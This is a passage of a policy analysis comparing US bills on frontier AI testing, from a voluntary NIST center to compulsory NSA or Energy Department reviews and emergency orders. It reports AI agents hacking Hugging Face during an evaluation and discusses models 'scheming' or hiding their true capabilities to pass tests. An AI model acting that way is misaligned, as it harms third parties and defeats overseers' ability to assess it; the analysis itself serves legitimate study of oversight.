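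Supporters of a non-regulatory center reply that drug companies and regulators largely agree on what a good trial looks like, so a company knows roughly what evidence to collect. No comparable agreement exists on how to show that a general-purpose model is safe. Requiring proof might therefore amount to a ban on new models, or lead regulators to approve the models with the most persuasive paperwork.

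The science of AI testing is still immature, which is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law yet, but it does not rule out every legal duty. A company can report a serious incident or hand over a model for testing before anyone agrees on a safety score. Unequal access to models also slows the science, because the center cannot compare models it does not receive.

The argument should also weaken as the tests improve. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented understanding the risks as a "first step" that would inform regulation. H.R. 9363 has no second step beyond an optional study of further authority, and it does not define how good measurement would have to become to justify one. The section would expire after five years, which would at least give Congress a reason to reconsider.

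### A tester's stake in its own results

The worry about a conflict of interest is mostly an inference, since the sponsors' public explanations do not mention it. Some officials and commentators have made similar arguments. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role* that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" NIST's scientific work, but he was complaining about politics rather than enforcement. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* calls for "nonpartisan technical experts" to evaluate frontier models, but does not say that these evaluators should have no power.

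An agency that regulated models using its own tests would probably face a conflict of interest. If it blocked a model and later work suggested the model was harmless, it would have to admit that it had cost a company a great deal of money for nothing, so it would have a reason to defend the original test. If it approved a model, it would have a reason to dismiss later evidence of danger, because that evidence would make the approval look careless.

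Enforcement could distort the center's work even if everyone involved were honest. A company facing a penalty would challenge the test in court, so the agency might choose tests that are easy to defend over tests that reveal more. Red teams often find problems by improvising, but a judge may prefer a fixed procedure that the agency applied to every company in the same way.

Congress has taken this kind of conflict seriously before. In 1974 it separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department so that investigators could criticize the department's regulators. But it lets NHTSA both test cars and enforce the rules for them. Neither choice shows how much regulatory power affects an agency's findings, and a frontier AI tester would differ from both agencies.

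A strong objection to this argument is that the center already has a stake in its results. It relies on developers' goodwill, so a harsh finding about one model could lead the developer to deny it access to the next. H.R. 9363 would also require the center to support continued American leadership in AI and to compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. Senator Budd's office praises the center for publicly highlighting how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. That duty and this kind of praise would give the center some reason to welcome results that favor American models over Chinese ones.

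Enforcement would add another conflict to these, as supporters can say, but a right of access would remove one, because the center would no longer need to please developers to see their models. Impartiality is therefore a stronger argument for keeping the center out of enforcement than for keeping its access voluntary.

Obernolte, the leading House sponsor, does not seem to treat the separation as a firm principle either. Cybersecurity Dive reported that his broader AI legislation would have the center certify private auditors of frontier developers, a role Transformer calls "regulator-adjacent". Deciding who can be an auditor is a regulatory power over the auditors, and it would give the center an interest in their doing well.

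### Speed of revision

Kelly made the argument about speed when she told CSIS that governments typically issue guidance and consider the job finished, whereas her staff would need to revise theirs "on a really fast timetable". She said that what was true now might not be true in six months. Regulations are harder to change than guidance because an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and prepare to defend the final rule in court. It has to repeat most of this for each substantial revision.

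In 2024, the Commerce Department produced voluntary AI guidance faster than binding rules. By late July, 270 days after Biden's order, NIST had released final guidance on secure software development, a plan for global AI standards and a supplement to its AI framework covering generative AI. The institute had also published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that administers export controls, was responsible for the order's compulsory reporting requirement and had not finished its rules. The comparison slightly favors NIST, since voluntary guidance needs less careful wording than binding rules.

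NIST does not always move as fast as it could. Kelly expected to finalize the misuse guidance by the end of 2024, but the institute issued a second draft in January 2025. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework, its best-known voluntary guide for companies, in 2014 and updated it in 2018 and 2024, a pace regulators could match. The sponsors' emphasis on consensus could slow the institute further, since its consortium already had 280 members with different interests in 2024.

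One objection is that revising a standard quickly achieves little if companies ignore it. Congress might get both quick revisions and compliance by requiring developers to follow a NIST standard and letting NIST update the details. But when a federal agency adopts an outside standard in a regulation, it generally adopts one edition and has to amend the regulation to adopt the next.

The Defense Department had a similar problem with the NIST security requirements in its contracts. When NIST published a third revision in May 2024, the department told contractors to keep following the second. Putting the standard in contracts made it binding but also slowed its replacement. That was probably worthwhile for security, because slightly old requirements that suppliers must follow protect more than new, optional ones. It is less clear that it would be worthwhile for AI, because a test of dangerous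 abilities can become obsolete much faster than advice about passwords.

### How companies adopted NIST's earlier frameworks

The case for voluntary standards also depends on companies following them, and NIST's two frameworks are the most relevant precedents. President Obama ordered the Cybersecurity Framework in 2013, and NIST wrote it over the following year with extensive help from industry. The original version sorted security work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. An organization compares its current practices with the ones it wants and decides which gaps to close. Because NIST sets no pass mark, the framework is easy to adopt, but it is hard to tell how much an organization has done by adopting it.

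The framework spread partly through government action. In 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to use it. The next year Ohio passed a law that gives companies a defense in some data breach lawsuits if their security programs follow a recognized framework, including NIST's. Companies could still refuse, but the legal consequences made the framework more attractive. NIST kept its cooperative relationship with industry while other parts of government attached those consequences, which supports Obernolte's idea of a center that supplies tools to bodies with legal authority.

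The AI Risk Management Framework followed a similar path. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023. Kelly said people use it "across the globe", but she gave no figures, and she ran an institute whose influence depended on such guidance. In 2025 Texas passed an AI law that protects some companies that discover their own violations, if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework.

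None of this shows how often the AI framework has changed a company's decision. A developer can organize its risk documents under NIST's four headings without changing which model it releases or when. The House Science Committee substitute for H.R. 9363 would require the center's director to assess whether companies are adopting the center's voluntary standards and what prevents them from doing so. That assessment would be more useful than a general claim of wide use, particularly if it examined what companies did differently because of the standards.

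Cybersecurity is also a fairly easy case for voluntary standards, because a company that secures its network protects itself. Kelly said that AI developers, too, had "a real incentive to get this right", because a serious failure could hold back the whole industry. That is plausible for an unreliable product that customers would stop buying, but less so when most of the harm would fall on outsiders and a delay would let a competitor release first. The AI framework advises stopping development and deployment when a system's risks are unacceptable, but it leaves the developer to decide when they are.

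## The case for compulsory testing and power to block release

Supporters of compulsory testing think deciding when a risk is unacceptable is too important to leave to the company that profits from a release. Most want compulsory access, a legal duty to hand over a model for testing. Many also want an agency to be able to block a model's release based on the test results. Congress could grant access without the power to block, and one of the two main bills would do roughly that.

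### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. The developer with the most dangerous model has the most reason to decline a test.
2. A developer that volunteers sets the terms and can withdraw.
3. If a bad result has no consequences, the developer need not change its plans.
4. A developer that delays a release loses business to competitors that do not.

If all four claims hold, voluntary testing works least well where the danger is greatest, and the remedy is an enforceable duty on every developer to submit to testing.

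A developer that volunteers for testing can withdraw, and it can ignore findings that have no legal force. Both points are true by definition, but they do not establish what developers actually do. A company might offer generous access for years, or cancel a release because its own staff found the results alarming. We can learn how often either happens only from the record of what developers have done.

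The Future of Life Institute's objection to the regulatory-use ban concerned what the government could do after a bad test result. *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024) argues for government "flexibility in considering whether intervention is necessary". Someone could support that flexibility and still want access to stay voluntary. The Future of Life Institute also welcomed the permanent legal basis that both bills would give the center.

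The claim about the riskiest developer needs evidence. Its best-known advocate is Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models. In his *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Gottheimer said the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He accepted that "good actors" had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but he did not trust that this would always be the norm, because "there are bad actors out there".

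Gottheimer named no bad actors, and his one example is of a developer that cooperated. His claim is a prediction about companies that have not yet faced the choice. It is reasonable, since a developer that suspects its model is dangerous can expect a bad result. But it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that findings have no consequences, because even a reckless developer has a strong reason to refuse a test only if the result could hurt it, for example through a lawsuit, an embarrassing publication or an export restriction.

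The more consequences Congress attaches to a finding, the more reason developers have to stop volunteering their models for testing. The argument still holds, but a power to block release needs compulsory access to go with it. Compulsory access can work without a power to block, as it does for the NTSB.

Competition is the hardest step to test. A month's delay might lose a developer its best customers or have almost no effect, and outsiders rarely see the figures. Developers' statements provide some evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he said Anthropic was already carrying out one part of his plan alone, but that the rest would need coordination across the industry and with governments. One would expect a company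 that fears losing ground by slowing down alone to say this, but also one that wants its rivals to slow down, so his statement is not conclusive.

Gottheimer told a Washington audience in November that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reported. The point about clearances is stronger, because money could fix the lack of capacity. A tester needs to know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and some of that knowledge is classified.

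Other organizations want similar powers, though they may not share all of this reasoning. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, released a roadmap that month calling for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the non-regulatory House bill in 2024, but in May 2026 it asked for a security review that companies must pass to win government contracts. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported that the group wanted the center to develop mandatory requirements and a new Commerce Department office to enforce them.

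### What the 2026 agent incidents added

Until the summer of 2026, the case for compulsion rested mostly on harms that might happen. In July, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Its AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

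Within days, two House members proposed a law on shutting down dangerous systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) linked several later proposals to the hack. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-September Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models.

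Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the incidents to press for a vote on a testing bill they had introduced a year earlier. They wrote in a letter that attacks by agent swarms had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to damage the country's cyber infrastructure, and added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

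The senators were right that the hack made the danger much harder to dismiss. The hack is weaker evidence that voluntary testing had failed, because nobody has shown that OpenAI refused a government test that would have revealed the problem. Some researchers also thought it misleading to call the agents "rogue", since they were pursuing a goal people had set. If the researchers are right, inspecting how OpenAI contained its agents might have been more useful than testing what the model could do.

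METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The harm came from the developer's own testing, not from a customer's use of a released product. A review that starts when a company is ready to release a model could miss this kind of incident. The hack is a vivid example for supporters of compulsory testing, but it makes a stronger case for access during development than for a check before release.

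The incidents also led Amodei to promise outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with desks, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment. Opponents of compulsion can cite those promises as a sign that developers respond to danger without a law. Supporters can reply that the companies made them only after a serious attack and remain free to end them.

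### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would give the testing job to the Energy Department and leave the center out. The department has some advantages, since its national laboratories design nuclear weapons, study biological threats and run some of the world's largest computers. The energy secretary would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment.

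The bill covers systems whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution that became law. A small model specialized in biology could therefore stay outside the program for years, however dangerous it was.

Each covered developer would have to take part in the program and hand over what the secretary asks for, which could include the system's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to begin a training run, so the duty seems to start well before release.

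The program would offer classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as a sophisticated criminal or foreign government. Officials would assess the likelihood of what the bill calls adverse AI incidents. These include loss of control over a system, its use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who built or operate it. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them.

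A developer that does not take part, or withholds requested material, may not deploy its system. Deployment includes selling the system, giving outsiders access to it and publishing it for download. The fine for breaking either duty is at least $1 million a day. At that rate, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which would ruin a small company but might not deter a very large one with a popular product. The bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be higher.

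The secretary would have no power to reject a model because it did badly in a test. A developer that had joined the program and answered every request could release its model even if a report described it as extremely dangerous. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, describes an earlier, now-defunct Senate bill that would have gone further by creating an AI Safety Review Office and prohibiting the deployment of risky models.

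The bill also leaves unclear when a developer would have met its duty to "participate". Since the program only has to "offer" testing, a developer could argue that it may release a model before the tests finish. The secretary could reply that leaving before a test ends is not participation. If the secretary prevailed, the developer might wait a long time, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test.

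*Review* (2025), from the security legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out that the Energy Department would get no regulatory oversight and no new funding, but still calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme". That description is fair if a regulator is any body that can punish companies for withholding information. The bill would create a duty and a penalty, which the codification bills do not. But developers would still decide whether to release a tested model.

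The senators seem to have planned for this to change. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The plan would cover standards, certification and licensing, and the secretary would update it at least once a year. The program would also prepare options, "including potential nationalization", for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks and could escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would use compulsory access to work out what the rules should be, which answers one criticism of H.R. 9363, that it has no comparable process for turning better measurement into rules.

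### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, after announcing it in September. The bill would make a model's release depend on the outcome of its review. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials to write regulations for covered foundation models, general-purpose models that other products build on.

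The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, would carry out the reviews. Developers would have to give it access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to explain how they trained the model, what safety tests they ran and how they planned to deploy it. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

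The agency would have 30 days for the review and could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer said he wants the government to test a model and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes". Although neither answer is an outright refusal, a recommendation the developer cannot carry out has the same effect.

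If the government does not finish its review in time, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from an agency that never decides, whether through caution, overwork or politics. Its main weakness is that the most capable models are likely to take longest to test, so the reviews that miss the deadline could be the most important ones. A developer might also gain by answering questions slowly, unless the review period starts only once the NSA has everything it needs. The agency's staffing therefore matters almost as much as its legal power.

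The bill would require something close to what the June executive order makes voluntary. The order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing or permits. A proposal by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would also require developers to give the NSA access at least 21 days before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

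The table compares the two main compulsory bills with the House codification bill.

| | H.R. 9363 | Risk Evaluation Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The center | Energy Department | NSA |
| May a developer refuse? | Yes | No | No |
| Time limit on the test | None | None | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 |
| Effect of a bad result on release | None | None | Developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
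| If the tester is late | Release was never in question | Unclear | Developer may release |

Both bills that would make testing compulsory give the work to an agency that already handles secret information on weapons or cyberattacks, so neither would turn the center into a regulator. A member of Congress could therefore vote for a non-regulatory center and for either bill without contradiction, although the government might then have two bodies testing the same models.

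### The biological weapon example under both bills

The unreleased model in the earlier example gives serious help with a biological weapon. Under H.R. 9363, its developer could withhold it from the center or ignore the center's warning.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that had trained a model with enough computation could not lawfully release it while withholding it from the Energy Department. The department could take the weights, remove the safeguards and have biologists check how much the model's answers would help. The developer would get a report describing the danger and recommending ways to contain it. A developer that had cooperated throughout could then release the dangerous model without paying a fine.

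The department's evidence would still be useful. S. 2938 does not ban the use of test results in regulation, so the Commerce Department could rely on the test when deciding whether to put export controls on the model. It would also avoid the dispute over who owns the result, which could arise under H.R. 9363. Congress would learn of the danger too, but perhaps only in the secretary's next annual update.

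Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have a month to find the problem, or two with an extension. It would probably need help from biologists elsewhere in the government, since its own expertise is in codes and computer networks. If it recommended stronger safeguards in time, the developer would generally have to put them in place before release. Someone would then need to test those safeguards, because a safeguard that blocks the testers' original questions may fail when a user rephrases them.

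But if the NSA were still waiting for the biologists on day 60, the developer could release the model even though the agency strongly suspected it was dangerous. Other officials might try to intervene under an emergency power such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, but the review would no longer block the model's release. The bill offers the best protection of the three in this example, but that protection depends on the government meeting its own deadline.

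### Delay

House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. A review of one or two months could slow innovation, because developers release new versions often and Gottheimer's bill would require another review after each substantial modification. A company that made four such changes a year could spend 120 days in review, or 240 if every review were extended, unless it continued its own work during the reviews. It would have a reason to hold back improvements, including security fixes, for one large release. Delay also harms safety when the model could help hospitals or power companies find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do.

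Gottheimer answered that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" but about deploying it safely. The bill's own terms are a better answer. Companies would know the longest they could have to wait, and because the duty applies to all covered developers, none would lose customers to an American rival for waiting. The executive order's 30-day window also suggests that the White House thinks some developers can accept a wait of that length, though developers who volunteer can choose which models to submit, while a legal duty would cover all their models.

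The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. American law can reach a foreign company that sells its model in the United States, but it can do little about a model that anyone can download from a server abroad. A month's delay does little harm to American developers when foreign models are far behind, but it harms them more and protects the public less as the gap narrows. A short review for a small number of models therefore seems reasonable unless the American lead at the time is very thin.

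### Leaks of model secrets

A government that can demand weights, code and training data would hold some of the most valuable commercial secrets. A spy who copied the weights of a leading model would get the model without paying to develop it, and could strip out its safeguards. Governments do not always keep such secrets safe. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, and criminals and foreign governments then used some of them in attacks around the world.

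The worry applies especially to S. 2938, which lets the secretary request weights and training data, among other things, and has no clause protecting trade secrets. General federal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets, but it cannot stop someone from stealing them.

Much of the risk of leaks, however, comes from copying the model, and testers often don't need a copy. They could work at the developer's offices, on its machines, and take away only their results. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks and company laptops shows that at least one developer thinks this is practical. Tests that retrain a model to remove its safeguards could also run on the developer's computers. Classified tests are more difficult, since the government would not want a company's staff to see its questions about weapons. A secure room at the company might solve that problem, at some expense. The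 danger of leaks is therefore a fairly weak reason to let developers refuse a test, though it is a good reason to write these arrangements into a bill.

### Capture by large firms

Capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the companies it oversees. It can happen through the rules themselves, because a large developer can pay lawyers and security staff to handle a month-long review and a small one may not be able to. When AI companies' leaders called for restraint in September 2026, President Trump was suspicious and asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". One answer is that companies sometimes ask for rules that hurt their smaller competitors more than themselves.

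Sponsors can reduce this problem by covering only the largest developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed applying its requirements to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold also leaves out small companies for now, but more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper, and Congress would have to vote to change it. A threshold based on size also misses small companies with dangerous models, so sparing small companies the burden reduces safety.

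Developers can also capture a regulator through its staff. Few experts can test frontier models, and many of them have worked for the leading developers or would like to. If an official's decision can delay a product worth billions of dollars, the developer has a strong reason to win that official over. A company could also cite the government's approval in court after its model caused harm.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would partly address the risk of capture by calling for third-party assessments and "blind" evaluations where feasible. Testers who do not know whose model they are examining would find it harder to favor a company, though an experienced tester might recognize a model from its style. Neither blind testing nor a size threshold removes the risk. On balance, capture is a more serious objection to a power to block than to compulsory access, since a tester that cannot delay a product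 has much less to offer a company.

### Unreliable tests as a gate

The most serious objection to a power to block release is that AI testing is immature. Suppose, hypothetically, that the government reviews 500 models, ten of which are dangerous, with a test that catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. One dangerous model would pass the government's review and go on sale. The test would flag the other nine along with 49 harmless models, so fewer than one in six flagged models would be dangerous.

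If a flag leads to another month of testing, 49 needless delays may be justified to stop nine models that could help someone cause mass deaths. But the test looks far too crude to justify a permanent ban. Real error rates may be higher or lower than these, and they are hard to estimate because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous.

False reassurance may be the greater danger. S. 2938 defines scheming to include a system "hiding its true capabilities", and a model that did this could pass a test it should have failed. Customers and officials might then be less cautious because the government had tested it. A report describing what the testers tried and what they could not rule out would mislead people less than a simple pass.

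The two bills deal with unreliable tests differently. Hawley and Blumenthal would not let a test result decide a release, and they would use the program to improve the tests. Gottheimer accepts the risk of acting on unreliable results, but he relies on the NSA's judgment and on changes to the model rather than a fixed passing score. His approach suits clear cases, such as a model that repeatedly gives correct instructions for a dangerous pathogen. It is much harder to justify when experts disagree about what a result means, and a cautious agency might recommend expensive changes just to avoid blame.

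These objections weaken the case for compulsory access less than the case for a power to block. The main drawbacks of compulsory access are the security risk and the staff time it takes, both of which Congress can limit, and it would produce the evidence needed to develop better tests. The same tests would have to be more reliable to justify blocking a release, so the case for that power is strongest where the potential harm is catastrophic, the finding is easy to repeat and the developer can get the decision reversed by fixing the fault.

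## Designs that separate testing from enforcement

Congress could have one body test models and give another the power to block them. It could also make access to models compulsory without granting any power to block them. Both options fall between a purely voluntary center and a full regulator.

People who want one body to test and another to enforce agree with supporters of a testing body that a tester with power to punish would have a stake in its own results. They also agree with supporters of a regulator that a developer with a dangerous model may refuse a voluntary test. The difficulty with their design is that one body finds the danger and another has to act on it in time. Congress has used this arrangement outside AI for decades, so there is some evidence about how well it works.

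### Investigators with subpoenas and no rules to enforce

Besides issuing subpoenas, the NTSB can enter an accident site, inspect records and test wreckage. If an airline refuses, the board can ask a federal court to order it to comply. Nobody has to adopt the changes the board recommends, but when it sends recommendations to the Transportation Secretary, the secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal.

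Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) reports out of lawsuits for damages, but the Federal Aviation Administration can use the board's conclusions to write a rule. Regulators are the people the NTSB most wants to persuade, whereas the regulatory-use ban in H.R. 9363 would protect AI developers from them.

The board has long reported that recipients adopt roughly four in five of its recommendations. That rate is high for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it should be discounted somewhat because the board does its own scoring and counts a small change to a checklist as much as a costly redesign. The rate also does not measure how long adoption took. The best-known slow case is positive train control, which automatically stops a train whose driver misses a signal. The board first recommended it in 1970. Congress made it compulsory on many lines in 2008, after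 a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020. By the board's count, about 300 people had died in crashes that positive train control could have prevented.

NIST, a non-regulatory agency, already has similar powers over building failures. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST's director send a team to investigate a failure that killed many people or could have done so. The team can enter the site, inspect records, preserve evidence and subpoena witnesses and documents. The act expressly gives NIST no authority to require anyone to adopt building standards, codes or practices.

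Adoption is harder to measure for buildings, because private groups write the model codes and states and cities decide whether to use them. NIST made 30 recommendations after investigating the collapse of the twin towers. The 2009 edition of the main model codes included 23 changes based on them, such as an extra stairway in very tall buildings and glowing markings on escape routes. One recommendation can lead to several code changes, so these numbers do not give an adoption rate. NIST's investigations can also be slow. Four years after the 2021 collapse of a condominium tower in Surfside, Florida, it had not published its final report.

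Both bodies normally start work after something has gone wrong. An AI version would suit an incident like the Hugging Face hack, because an investigator with subpoena power could have demanded OpenAI's records. For the investigator to examine a model before release, Congress would need to set a different trigger, such as the start of a large training run. The investigator could then have examined the model in the biological weapon example without the developer's agreement and published a warning, but the developer could still have released the model.

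### A center that licenses auditors

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have gone further by giving the center a regulatory role. Obernolte wrote the 269-page discussion draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and they released it on 4 June 2026, as Saxena reports. Independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that the center licenses, would do most of the checking.

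*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes the draft as moving the center out of NIST and making it a separate regulatory agency. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives is less explicit. Under it, the Commerce Secretary would establish the center and appoint its director, who would collaborate with NIST's laboratories. That wording fits a center outside NIST, but no clause expressly removes the center from NIST.

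The draft divides rulemaking between the center's director and the Commerce Secretary. The director would write the rules for auditors, covering who qualifies, which conflicts of interest disqualify an auditor, what an audit must include and when an auditor loses its license. The Secretary, in consultation with the director, would write the rules for what developers disclose, including the "minimum quality" of those disclosures.

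Bullock thinks these rulemaking powers are the most valuable part of the draft. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. But a company can comply with vague generalities, and Bullock describes the framework from Elon Musk's xAI that way. A federal rule could require frameworks to meet a minimum standard of quality.

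The draft's duties would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $50 million would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the center within 15 days about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. Those with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire a licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The center could then ask for the full audit report and the material behind it, but not the model itself.

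The auditor would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A private auditor might therefore have to weigh a model's value to medicine against the chance that it helps someone start an epidemic, a largely political judgment that better testing would not settle.

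#### Penalties, and advice a developer can ignore

A developer that broke the disclosure rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The same maximum would apply to a large developer that failed to hire an auditor, denied the auditor access, did not file its own report on the audit or did not keep records. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets $1 million as a minimum.

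The center could not impose these penalties. It would refer cases to the Attorney General, who could sue for the money and ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue. The center could directly punish only auditors, by suspending or revoking their licenses.

The list of violations does not include ignoring an auditor's advice. Bullock points out that a developer that hires an auditor and opens its records may not have to act meaningfully on the auditor's recommendations. It would have to describe the corrective actions it had taken, "if any", so it could apparently comply by reporting that it had taken none.

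Two other clauses narrow the gap somewhat. A large developer must follow its own safety framework, so it could face penalties for ignoring advice to keep a promise in that framework. The center's rules must also cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a determined director might apply that phrase to developers. Bullock warns that courts have become skeptical of such broad readings and would prefer Congress to write a clear duty into the law. He also reports that Trahan's office seemed willing to fix the problem.

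The draft keeps the regulatory-use ban, which conflicts with the center's new job. The ban covers information that companies provide under the center's listed duties, which include reviewing audit results and referring violations to the Attorney General. A developer facing a penalty of $1 million a day would probably argue that the ban stops the government from using the developer's audit report to penalise it. The better reading is that the ban doesn't apply, because developers file those reports under the separate auditing section, which the ban does not mention.

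The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the center and lets it charge fees to auditors and large developers. The center, the disclosure duties and the audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor, which would leave about two years to see whether the system works.

In the biological weapon example, nobody would have to test the model before release. The auditor reviews the developer's practices twice a year and might not examine this model in time. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessment when it released the model and could not knowingly mislead the public. If its framework promised to hold back such a model, the release would break the law and the Attorney General could go to court. But the developer writes the framework, so it could drop the promise, release the model and publish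 its reasons up to 30 days after the change, unless Commerce had written a rule to prevent this.

### The FRONTIER Act

In their next bill, the sponsors took the regulatory role away from the center. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which he and Trahan introduced in July, gives that role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. H.R. 9363 keeps the center inside NIST with no power over developers. If Congress passed both bills, the center would test models and private auditors would assess the largest developers' safeguards. The under secretary would license the auditors and write the rules, and the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to stop a model.

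This separates testing from enforcement much more cleanly than the June draft did, but the sponsors have not connected the parts very well. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not mention the center. The center's testers might know more about a model than anyone else in government, yet the Secretary would have to consult only the under secretary before issuing an order.

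The FRONTIER Act kept the published frameworks, the reports on new models, the incident reports, the licensed auditors and the penalties of up to $1 million a day.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses auditors | The center | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Which developers need a licensed auditor | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
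| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Where an auditor must send an urgent warning | Attorney General, within seven days | Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |

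Under the spending thresholds, only a few companies would need a licensed auditor. Developers in a middle tier, with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, but not of whether those frameworks are any good. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that tying coverage to spending lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheaper to build, only Congress could extend the rules to developers whose spending fell below the thresholds.

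#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

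According to Trahan's office, no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. This would give developers a clear procedure, but the department could presumably no longer use export controls, which the government has already used, to deal with an imminent catastrophe.

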